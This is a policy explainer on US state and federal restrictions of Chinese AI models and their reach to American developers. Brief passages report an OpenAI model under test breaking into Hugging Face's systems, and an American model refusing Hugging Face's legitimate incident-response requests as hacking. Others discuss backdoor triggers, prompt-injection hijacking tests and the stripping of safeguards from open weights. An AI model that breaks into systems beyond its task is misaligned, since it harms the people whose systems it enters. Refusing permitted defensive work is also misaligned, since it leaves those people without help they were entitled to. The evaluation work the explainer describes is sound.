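# US restrictions on Chinese AI models and their effect on American AI developers

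## Chinese AI models in the United States and the two claims about restricting them

Since January 2025, American states, federal agencies and Congress have restricted the use of artificial intelligence models made in China, mostly on government devices and in government work. These are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and their makers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The companies release many of their models as "open-weight", publishing the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can download, run and modify them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other American frontier labs, which train the most capable models, mostly keep their weights private and sell access.

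Critics and supporters of the restrictions argue over two claims. One is that acting against Chinese models takes the place of regulating American labs. The other is that legal tools built for Chinese models later apply to American developers. Both claims depend on what it means for an American to "use" a Chinese model, which can describe situations with quite different risks.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

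The simplest way to use a Chinese AI model is through the developer's own app, website or programming interface (API), which sends every prompt to the Chinese company. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, a briefing from an American nonprofit, warns that DeepSeek collects a lot of user data and that China's intelligence laws give the Communist Party access to data held by companies based there.

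An American company can instead download the weights and run the model on its own machines for paying customers. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its developer site, and specialist hosting firms offer other Chinese models. The customer's prompts go to the American host and don't have to reach the Chinese developer.

The last way to use a Chinese model is to download it and host it privately. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, did this in 2026 after an OpenAI model under test broke into its systems. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an American closed model refused Hugging Face's requests for help with the break-in because it misclassified them as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own infrastructure. Smaller Chinese models can run on a phone, but the largest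 need far more hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at roughly four bits each.

The data risk depends almost entirely on how a user reaches the model, but censorship depends on it only in part. The China Media Project, a research group, found that DeepSeek's website refuses questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan that another copy of the model will answer. But bias can be in the model's weights as well as in a website filter, and Lingua Sinica reports that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still repeat Communist Party claims about Taiwan.

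Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. A developer could train a model to act normally until a trigger appears and then, for example, write insecure code. Running the model on an American server would not remove this behaviour, because it would be in the weights. The nearest evidence concerns political slant, not sabotage. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line embedded in them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, lists no test for planted triggers among the benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

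CAISI does test for a related weakness, hijacking, in which an outsider puts malicious instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. The results vary among Chinese models, which does not fit well with the idea that Chinese origin by itself predicts the weakness. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack that CAISI tried, although it gave way sooner than American closed models to attacks that CAISI developed against it.

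Misuse is a separate problem because the danger comes from the user, not from China. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for abuse and block it, but someone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals. CAISI warns that this is true however well the safeguards perform in testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The model completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in one of ten attempts. The best public American models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, succeeded in six and seven of ten. An American open-weight model of the same ability as Kimi K3 would pose the same misuse risk.

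### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can patch it, cut off a customer or withdraw it altogether. Published weights are files, and copies keep working on other people's machines even if the developer removes the original page. DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both came with licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek*. A government can forbid its agencies to use such a model, or penalise a cloud company that hosts it, but it cannot get the copies back. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, describes the misuse risk from open models' growing cyber abilities as "persistent and irreversible". Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push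 to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably true for hobbyists, but much less so for listed companies, which have compliance departments.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt its weights to a particular job. This produces a derivative model, as does merging, compressing or distilling other models. For example, Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Anyone drafting a ban on "Chinese models" has to decide whether it covers derivatives like Composer 2. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Relatively few American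 companies train derivatives themselves, though. In a September 2026 survey described in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), 10% of AI developers trained models further, up from 6% a year before, and most of those relied on outside partners.

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model gains some of the stronger model's skill. The developer needs only ordinary customer access, not the stronger model's weights, so closed models can be distilled too. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so some models in circulation have an American base and Chinese training data. The political dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Anthropic, OpenAI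 and Google DeepMind had all documented large distillation campaigns, and that Anthropic attributed those against its models to several Chinese labs. Chan called the campaigns serious but added that distillation improves a model only so far and does not fully explain China's progress.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and made its weights free to download. Investors were alarmed by how close a little-known Hangzhou startup had come to the American labs, and NVIDIA suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Luong reads the release as a signal that Chinese labs could approach the frontier despite American export controls on chips. NIST later reported that one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, which complicates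 the claim that DeepSeek's models were cheaper. By then, a first round of proposed restrictions was well under way, and states and federal agencies had begun to bar DeepSeek from government devices.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 renewed the debate over Chinese models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. By the time Moonshot released the weights on July 27, the Trump administration had revived the idea of restricting Chinese models, this time for private companies as well as for government. Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, by methods that ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reported as "covert" but not necessarily illegal. Moonshot denies the accusation.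 The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Just Security quotes, thought the dates made it unlikely that K3 was distilled from Fable 5.

### How much Americans use them

Nobody knows the total use of Chinese AI models in the United States, because people can run open weights on any machine with enough computing power and, as Meinhardt and colleagues observe, no central source records this use. Each available figure measures something narrower.

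The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models and counts the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens worldwide, or about 53%, in the week to November 22, 2026. For American companies alone, 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* gives a share of about 58% in July 2026, up from under 10% in early 2025. An article by 许 on the same financial news site, *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, puts the peak for American companies at 46%. Both articles show a steep rise. A difference in date or definition might explain the gap between their figures, but neither gives enough detail to tell.

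OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they are more likely than most to switch for a lower price. Automated agents generate about 80% of the tokens. The count excludes companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Chinese models account for only a small share of what American enterprises spend on AI models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business AI from a venture firm that has backed Anthropic, draws on a September 2026 survey of about 400 American decision-makers. According to its figures, as given by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, open-weight models accounted for 19% of the tokens that American enterprises used but only 4% of their spending on models. Chinese companies' models made up 89% of that 4%, with Kimi alone at 61%, so the Chinese share works out to roughly 3.6% of enterprise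 model spending. Much of the difference between token share and spending share is due to price, because open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed ones about $0.70.

Ramp, a business payments company, counts customers instead. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that 6.1% of businesses that pay for AI were paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Those platforms also serve American models, and the measure misses anyone who downloads the weights for free. ABC News cites an estimate that the Kimi app was downloaded 86,000 times in the United States in the week after K3 came out.

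American users of Chinese models mostly want something cheap and good enough. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has also turned to Chinese models to cut costs, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. A restriction on private use would therefore affect many American companies, even though Chinese models take only a small part of the money now going to the frontier labs.

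### Substitution and spillover

An origin-based restriction applies to a model because of the country or company that made it. A capability-based rule applies because of what the model can do or how its developer trained it, regardless of who the developer is. Nearly all measures against Chinese models so far are origin-based, while most proposals for regulating frontier labs are capability-based.

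*Substitution* is the claim that restricting Chinese models takes the place of regulating American frontier labs, and that lawmakers would have done more to regulate those labs without the measures on China. The best evidence for it would be a documented trade, such as a sponsor dropping a domestic testing bill in return for a ban on Chinese models, or an official answering a call for domestic rules by pointing to the ban. It would count against substitution if the same legislators pushed both kinds of rule, if domestic rules passed in the same months as the restrictions, or if domestic rules stalled over objections that opponents had raised before R1 existed.

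The pattern of bans passing while domestic rules fail is weak evidence that the bans are a substitute for the rules. An administration that disliked regulation at home and distrusted China would produce the same pattern without trading one for the other. The argument that rules would slow American labs in a race with China is not evidence of substitution either, because it depends on the rivalry and would apply even if nobody had ever banned a Chinese model.

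*Spillover* is the claim that laws, lists or powers made for Chinese models end up binding American developers. Spillover and substitution can both be true, since Congress might leave the frontier labs alone and still restrict a startup that builds on Kimi. Spillover takes three forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest claim, *direct reach*, is that a rule about Chinese models binds the American companies that use them. For example, a software firm might lose a federal contract because its product runs on Qwen. Statutes that cover contractors, hosting companies or derivative models would support this claim, as would companies dropping a Chinese model to comply. Exemptions for commercial use or a ban limited to government devices would weaken it.

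*Reuse of a power* would mean that an agency uses a legal authority made for foreign suppliers against an American developer. Evidence of this would be an order against an American company that cites the same statute or list. If Congress wrote the power years ago for foreign telecoms equipment, such an order would show that powers made for foreign suppliers can be used against American companies, but not that the recent measures on Chinese AI caused that use. A court ruling that confined the power to foreign adversaries would be strong evidence against this form of spillover.

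*Copying of design* is slower and harder to prove. Legislators might define "derivative model" or impose a duty on cloud hosts in a law on Chinese models, then reuse that language in a law that covers American ones. Matching text would be good evidence of copying, and a sponsor's statement that the earlier law was the template would be better. Resemblance alone would be weak evidence, because safety testing and similar ideas have their own domestic history. A rule that covered both countries' models from the start, like the testing regime advocated in Just Security, would not be spillover, though its passage would count against substitution.

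## Bans on Chinese AI in state and federal government

American governments first restricted Chinese AI on the devices they own. A governor or an agency head can tell employees what software to use without waiting for a legislature, so the first bans on DeepSeek came within weeks of R1's release, almost a year before Congress passed one. Most of the later rules also apply only to government work. The rules vary widely in which models they cover, and the best-known federal ban covers fewer than most summaries suggest.

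### State bans

Texas was the first state to ban DeepSeek from state-issued devices. Governor Greg Abbott announced the ban on January 31, 2025, and it also covered RedNote, Webull and other Chinese social media and stock-trading apps. New York and Virginia followed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Three States Ban DeepSeek Use on State Devices and Networks* (2025). New York's directive, quoted in Tech.co's *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*, bars DeepSeek's app from devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. The state said it was concerned that DeepSeek could "harvest user data and steal technology secrets".

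Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, both members of the House intelligence committee, then pressed the other states to follow. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) reported that they wrote to 47 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., presumably leaving out the three governors who had already acted. Their March 3 letter warned that users were unknowingly giving contracts and financial records to the Chinese Communist Party, as quoted in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity.

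Three days later, *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (Office of the Tennessee Governor, 2025) announced a ban on DeepSeek and Manus. Manus, an AI agent, had launched that same day, so its ban cannot have rested on much testing. The announcement called Manus Alibaba-owned, although a startup named Butterfly Effect had built it. Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, later banned both products and "similar harmful technologies" in a memo to agency heads, Government Technology reported. Kansas put its ban in a statute, House Bill 2313 of 2025, which covers DeepSeek and other AI platforms that a "country of concern" controls.

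BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* adds Iowa, South Dakota, Arkansas and Georgia, as well as Pennsylvania's Treasury Department, which banned DeepSeek only from its own computers. That makes at least ten states. The number is probably higher, because a state technology office can add a product to its list of prohibited software without announcing it. More than half of the states eventually banned TikTok from state devices, and Government Technology described the DeepSeek bans as following that precedent.

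| State | When | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | January 2025, widened January 2026 | Governor's order and prohibited technologies list | DeepSeek at first, now most large Chinese AI developers |
| New York | February 2025 | Governor's directive | DeepSeek's app on state-managed devices and networks |
| Virginia | February 2025 | Governor's executive order | DeepSeek on state devices and networks |
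| Tennessee | March 2025 | List of platforms prohibited on the state network | DeepSeek and Manus |
| Alabama | March 2025 | Governor's memo and unauthorised software list | DeepSeek, Manus and "similar" technologies |
| Kansas | 2025 | Statute | DeepSeek and other AI platforms under the control of a country of concern |
| Iowa, South Dakota, Arkansas, Georgia | After Texas | State bans on government use | DeepSeek; the last three also ban RedNote and Lemon8 |

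Texas Governor Abbott has since gone much further than the other governors in the table. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) added 26 names to the state's list on January 26, 2026. They include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make Qwen, Kimi and GLM respectively, as well as MiniMax, Baidu, StepFun and Baichuan. The retailer Shein, the router maker TP-Link and the battery maker CATL were also added. Abbott acted on a threat assessment by Texas Cyber Command, a state agency set up in June 2025, and put that agency in charge of proposing further names. The announcement gives no findings about individual companies.

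A ban on an app does not prevent officials from using the model in other ways. A New York official who tries a DeepSeek model on an American host's website, for example, has not downloaded DeepSeek's app. The Texas list names companies instead of apps, which gives officials a stronger basis for banning a Kimi or Qwen model wherever it runs. But neither the Texas announcement nor Alabama's phrase about similar technologies makes clear whether downloaded weights count.

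### The first federal agencies to act

Federal agencies also began restricting DeepSeek one at a time. In January 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, blocked access to it after reports that employees were using it on department devices. The Navy told service members not to use it "in any capacity", which is broader than a network block because it also covers their own phones. NASA restricted it too, according to *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security. By March, Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek on government devices, according to Reuters' sources.

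Each agency's ban applied only to its own staff and networks, and the agency head could reverse it as easily as issue it.

### Section 1532 and the Pentagon

Congress included its first ban on Chinese AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which the Senate passed on December 17, 2025 and President Trump signed the next day. Section 1532, which applies to the Department of Defense and its contractors, requires a ban on the DeepSeek corporate family and lets the Secretary of Defense decide whether to ban other Chinese developers. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

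Subsection (a)(1) gave the Secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer (the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek), or by one of High Flyer's affiliates.

Subsection (a)(2) covers other Chinese developers. It says the Secretary "shall consider issuing" guidance to remove AI made by a "covered artificial intelligence company" that the Secretary determines to be a national security risk. A developer meets that definition if it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is under the unmitigated control or influence of one of those countries. It also qualifies if it is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted foreign parties, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the section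 1260H list. Moonshot meets the definition because it is based in Beijing. But the Secretary can comply with the subsection by considering guidance and deciding not to issue it.

In the statute, only a link to DeepSeek or High Flyer makes a model covered AI, but many summaries describe a broader rule. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a client note from the law firm Freshfields, lists four routes into "Covered AI": a link to DeepSeek or High Flyer, domicile in or control by one of the four countries, the screening list, and the military companies list. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, from the law firm WilmerHale, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) both describe a flat ban on AI from the four countries. Following these broader readings may be prudent for a company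 that wants to avoid trouble, but Section 1532 does not itself stop a defense contractor from using Kimi K3 or Qwen; a prohibition would take guidance from the Secretary.

The definition of High Flyer's affiliates is much broader. It covers any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or "supports", and any entity in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20%. The law sets no minimum for funding or support, and the affiliate does not have to be Chinese. The law would therefore cover an American startup that had taken a small investment from High Flyer, but it would not cover Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, until the Secretary acted.

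The ban also covers "successor" AI, so DeepSeek cannot avoid it by releasing a new version or renaming a model. The ban depends on who developed the model, so it applies to DeepSeek's weights on an American server as well as to its app, and to the small models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. The text is much less clear about a model that an American company fine-tunes from DeepSeek's weights. Section 1532 does not mention derivatives or define "successor", and Freshfields expects that word to raise difficult questions of interpretation.

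Under subsection (a)(3), starting 30 days after enactment, contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. For example, a software firm could not use DeepSeek to write code for an Air Force system, but its marketing staff could use it for work unconnected with the contract. If the Secretary issues guidance against another Chinese developer, the ban on contractors automatically extends to that developer's models. Freshfields expects the Pentagon to require companies, including subcontractors, to certify that they comply. A false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who deceive it.

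The Secretary can waive any of these bans case by case. The permitted grounds are scientific research; evaluation, training or testing for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other military operations; and "mission critical functions". Whoever grants a waiver must also take steps to reduce the risk. The waivers let the Pentagon study DeepSeek's models. The last ground is broad enough that an official could argue it covers ordinary use.

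### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

Section 6604 of the same act, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards within 60 days for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and classified information. The requirement also covers systems that a contractor or anyone else runs for an intelligence agency.

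Section 6604 uses a different definition. It covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" and does not mention High Flyer, ownership stakes or other Chinese companies. Section 1532 bans "artificial intelligence developed by DeepSeek" at the Pentagon, which plainly includes a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a closed government network. It is debatable whether such a copy is also "the DeepSeek application" under section 6604. In the standards, the Director must include exceptions for national security and research, and rules for limiting the risk when an agency uses an exception.

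### The removal order for civilian agencies

Neither section covers the civilian government. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) filled most of that gap with an order signed on July 24, 2026 and made public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) describes the Federal Register notice. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and must remove their products from agency systems, though an agency can ask for an exception. The order excludes the agencies' national security systems, which Section 6604 covers only if an intelligence agency, or someone acting for one, operates them.

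DHS acted under an existing law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows an interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, to recommend that agencies exclude a risky supplier. The council recommended excluding DeepSeek, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That is wider than anything in section 1532 because it can include an American company's product that contains DeepSeek. It is also harder to carry out, and Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points to the difficulty of tracking third-party products. For example, Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on Kimi, but a buyer cannot tell that from the brand name. Agencies will probably have to ask their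 suppliers which models they use and rely on the answers.

DHS gave several reasons, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report. Using DeepSeek could send sensitive data to China and produce "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government agencies, and the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The data warning mainly concerns DeepSeek's own app and API, and DHS raised malware only as a possibility. In a July memo, DHS also told agencies to monitor traffic to and from government websites for risks from DeepSeek. Such monitoring could reveal connections to DeepSeek's servers, but not a model running inside a supplier's software.

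### Contract rules so far

The Pentagon had to act on section 1532 by mid-January 2026. On June 29, it issued new supply-chain security rules as part of its main contract rules, but the cover memo of the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) does not list section 1532 among the laws they implement. The memo for the July revision also omits it. *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, described the rulemaking for the act as still under way around that time. The duty on contractors does not depend on these rules, since the statute itself says that "no contractor may" use covered AI. But without a standard clause or certification, there is less for companies to sign and for contracting officers to check.

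The June rules implemented section 805 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, which stops the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending contracts with companies on the section 1260H list. Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) describes this as the first phase of removing Chinese military-linked companies from the defense supply chain. Alibaba, a large AI developer, is on the list and has sued. On July 5 a federal court in California temporarily lifted a related rule for Alibaba that keeps the Pentagon from hiring companies whose lobbyists also work for listed firms. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War told contracting officers in July to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose, so Alibaba cannot sell Qwen to the Pentagon directly. But the ban does not cover Qwen's published weights, which an American contractor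 can download without a contract with Alibaba.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, has proposed a broader rule. Its March 2026 draft would have required contractors to use AI developed in the United States, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. As written, that would exclude French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. The March draft covered all AI systems, but GSA's June revision applies mainly to large language models. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warned that contractors who broke the final rule could lose their contracts and have to pay to shut down the noncompliant system. The rule was not yet final when the firm wrote in late June.

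### Three bills that Congress has not passed

Three bills from 2025 would have gone further than agencies had by then. None has become law, and all three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. More recent efforts include section 1651 of the fiscal 2027 NDAA and the China FIREWALL Act.

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, the simplest of the bills, would ban DeepSeek from federal government devices. Gottheimer and LaHood introduced it in February 2025, a few weeks before they wrote to the governors, and 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to act. Section 1532, section 6604 and the DHS order now do most of what it would do. A statute would still be harder to undo than the DHS order, which a later secretary could withdraw.

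A bill from Senators Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, would forbid federal contractors to use DeepSeek's application, or a successor from High Flyer or a company it owns, in work on a federal contract. Under the *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the Commerce Secretary could waive the ban for research or when a contract's national security purpose required it. Section 1532 has since created a similar duty for defense contracts, so the bill would mainly add contractors to other agencies. It would also require a report to Congress within a year on AI from China and the other three countries, covering censorship, propaganda, data storage and whether chips obtained in breach of export controls had helped to train the models. The report would give Congress public evidence on which to base a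 wider ban, which the existing rules mostly lack.

Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea within 60 days of enactment. The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would then update it at least every 180 days. Agency heads would have to "review and consider" removing the listed products by day 90. Agencies could therefore start their reviews up to three months before suppliers saw the list.

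To get a model off the list, its owner would have to certify that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and the council would have to review the evidence and agree. Removal would depend only on the model's origin, so Moonshot could not get Kimi off the list by showing that it was secure. The bill counts a company as a foreign adversary entity if it is based in one of the four countries, or if people or companies from those countries own at least 20% of it or direct or control it. The draft applies that test to companies in the section on removal but defines the list itself by "foreign adversary", which means the country. The council would presumably include companies anyway, since a list of AI made by governments would miss almost every model that Congress was worried about.

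An agency head could approve exceptions for research, testing and training, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and to avoid putting critical work at risk. The agency would have to notify the budget office and two congressional committees in writing. FDD supports the aim of protecting government data but worries about how the exceptions would work in practice. It points out that cuts to the federal workforce have left few people with the expertise to judge them, and that waiting for waivers from an earlier ban on Chinese drones delayed research and operations. Under the text, an agency could keep a model after reviewing it and considering its removal, although FDD says that agencies would be banned from using the listed tools.

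### The Huawei precedent

Lawyers compare these rules with section 889 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which shut Huawei and other Chinese telecoms and camera makers out of federal contracting. Freshfields calls the approach a "familiar playbook". Congress names a few companies, adds a way to extend the ban to others, lets officials grant waivers and leaves contractors to do much of the checking.

The Pentagon's contract rules require bidders to declare whether they will supply banned telecoms equipment. If a bidder answers no, the contracting officer can rely on that answer unless there is an independent reason to doubt it. If it answers yes, it must give details, and the officer cannot award it the contract without a waiver. Companies have spent years building systems to answer these questions, and the Pentagon could add a question about DeepSeek fairly easily.

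But section 889 is much broader in scope than section 1532. It applies across the federal government, and its second part bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses the banned equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. A Huawei router in a company's commercial office can therefore put its federal contracts at risk. Section 1532 covers only what a contractor does in performing a defense contract.

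In another respect, section 1532 is stricter. Section 889 applies when banned equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or critical technology within it. Section 1532 has no such threshold, so even a small DeepSeek feature in a minor tool counts if someone uses it on the contract. This rule is awkward to apply to software. A company can find a Huawei router by looking for it, but a language model may come from a supplier several steps removed, under another company's brand, and the supplier can replace it overnight.

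### What the bans mean for private use

Apart from the Navy's order to its service members about DeepSeek, none of these rules stops Americans from using DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen privately. The state bans cover public employees, public devices and public networks. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the DHS order does not apply to private businesses or individuals. Section 6604 covers only intelligence systems. American companies can still host Chinese models for commercial customers, and banks and hobbyists can still run them.

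Companies that work for the government also face limits. Section 1532 directly restricts what defense contractors may use in their government work. The DHS order does not stop a software company from building on DeepSeek, but it keeps civilian agencies from buying the resulting product. The Cassidy–Rosen bill would directly restrict contractors for every federal agency, while the other two bills cover the government's own use. Even the Cassidy–Rosen bill would let contractors use DeepSeek for their commercial customers, whereas the second part of section 889 bars contractors from using Huawei equipment even for commercial work.

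## Proposals to restrict private use of Chinese models

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, a senator proposed making it a crime to import Chinese AI. Later in 2025, the Trump administration considered milder limits on private use but dropped them. It returned to the idea when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. None of these proposals had taken effect by early December 2026.

### Senator Hawley's decoupling bill

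Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on January 29, 2025 to end American help for Chinese AI. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* described this goal as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The bill would ban exports of AI technology to China, joint research with Chinese organisations and investment in Chinese AI. It would also ban imports of AI technology from China, the provision that would affect Americans who use Chinese models.

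Section 3 of the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would prohibit "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. The ban would begin 180 days after enactment, and the Commerce Secretary would have to issue rules for it within 90 days.

The bill takes its penalties for illegal imports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual could also go to prison for up to 20 years. An importer who broke it by accident could owe a civil penalty, which the 2018 act set at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit downloads of models such as R1 and that companies could face fines of $100 million.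 The $100 million fine comes from section 4, which bans AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. Section 4 also bans transferring "information relating to research" directly from a Chinese company. A prosecutor might try to apply this to a download from Moonshot's own website, but that would stretch the wording.

The bill does not define "importation". It takes its definition of "export" from the 2018 act, which covers transmitting an item out of the country in any manner, and so includes sending a file. Trade law has sometimes treated imports more narrowly. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the US International Trade Commission could not block digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan, because the "articles" that the commission may exclude are physical things. But Hawley's bill bans imports of "technology", which it defines to include software,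 so a court would probably count a download from a server in China as an import.

But most Americans don't get their weights from a server in China. Suppose Moonshot uploads Kimi to an American repository's server in Virginia and a company in Ohio downloads it. Moonshot has brought the file into the country, and the Ohio company has only moved it from one state to another. The bill's export ban expressly covers transfers within China, but its import ban has no matching language for transfers within the United States. The bill also doesn't ban possession or use, so anyone could download existing models during the 180 days before the import ban began and keep running them afterwards. Commerce might try to use its rules to close some of these gaps, though a court could object if the rules went well beyond importing.

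In other respects the bill is far too broad. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) noted that its definition of AI covers almost any software that uses computation to make decisions, collect data or interact with people. PyTorch, the library most developers use to build neural networks, and NumPy, a basic mathematics library, both contain code from engineers at Chinese organisations. OpenAI almost certainly uses both. The bill's definition of technology also includes circuit boards, memory and hard drives made to run AI, so the ban could stop an American lab from buying parts for its servers.

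Gupta and Reddie thought the bill was unlikely to pass without major changes. *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, shows it still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

### The measures that officials stopped in 2025

The administration's own plans were less drastic and stayed private for about a year. In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that officials had considered four measures in 2025:

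- adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List
- publishing a security advisory about the labs
- issuing an executive order that would make American hosts liable for security breaches
- writing Commerce Department rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers

Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four.

This account comes from anonymous sources close to the administration, and neither the White House nor Commerce answered Axios' requests for comment. Uko gives a very similar account but relies on Axios, so it is not independent confirmation. It is fairly safe to conclude that officials discussed all four ideas, but much less certain how close any of them came to being adopted. The administration never published a text showing exactly who would have been subject to each measure.

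### What an Entity List entry does

The Entity List is an export control. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a foreign organisation by majority vote. The committee must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Once an organisation is listed, anyone who wants to send it American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needs a licence, which Commerce often refuses.

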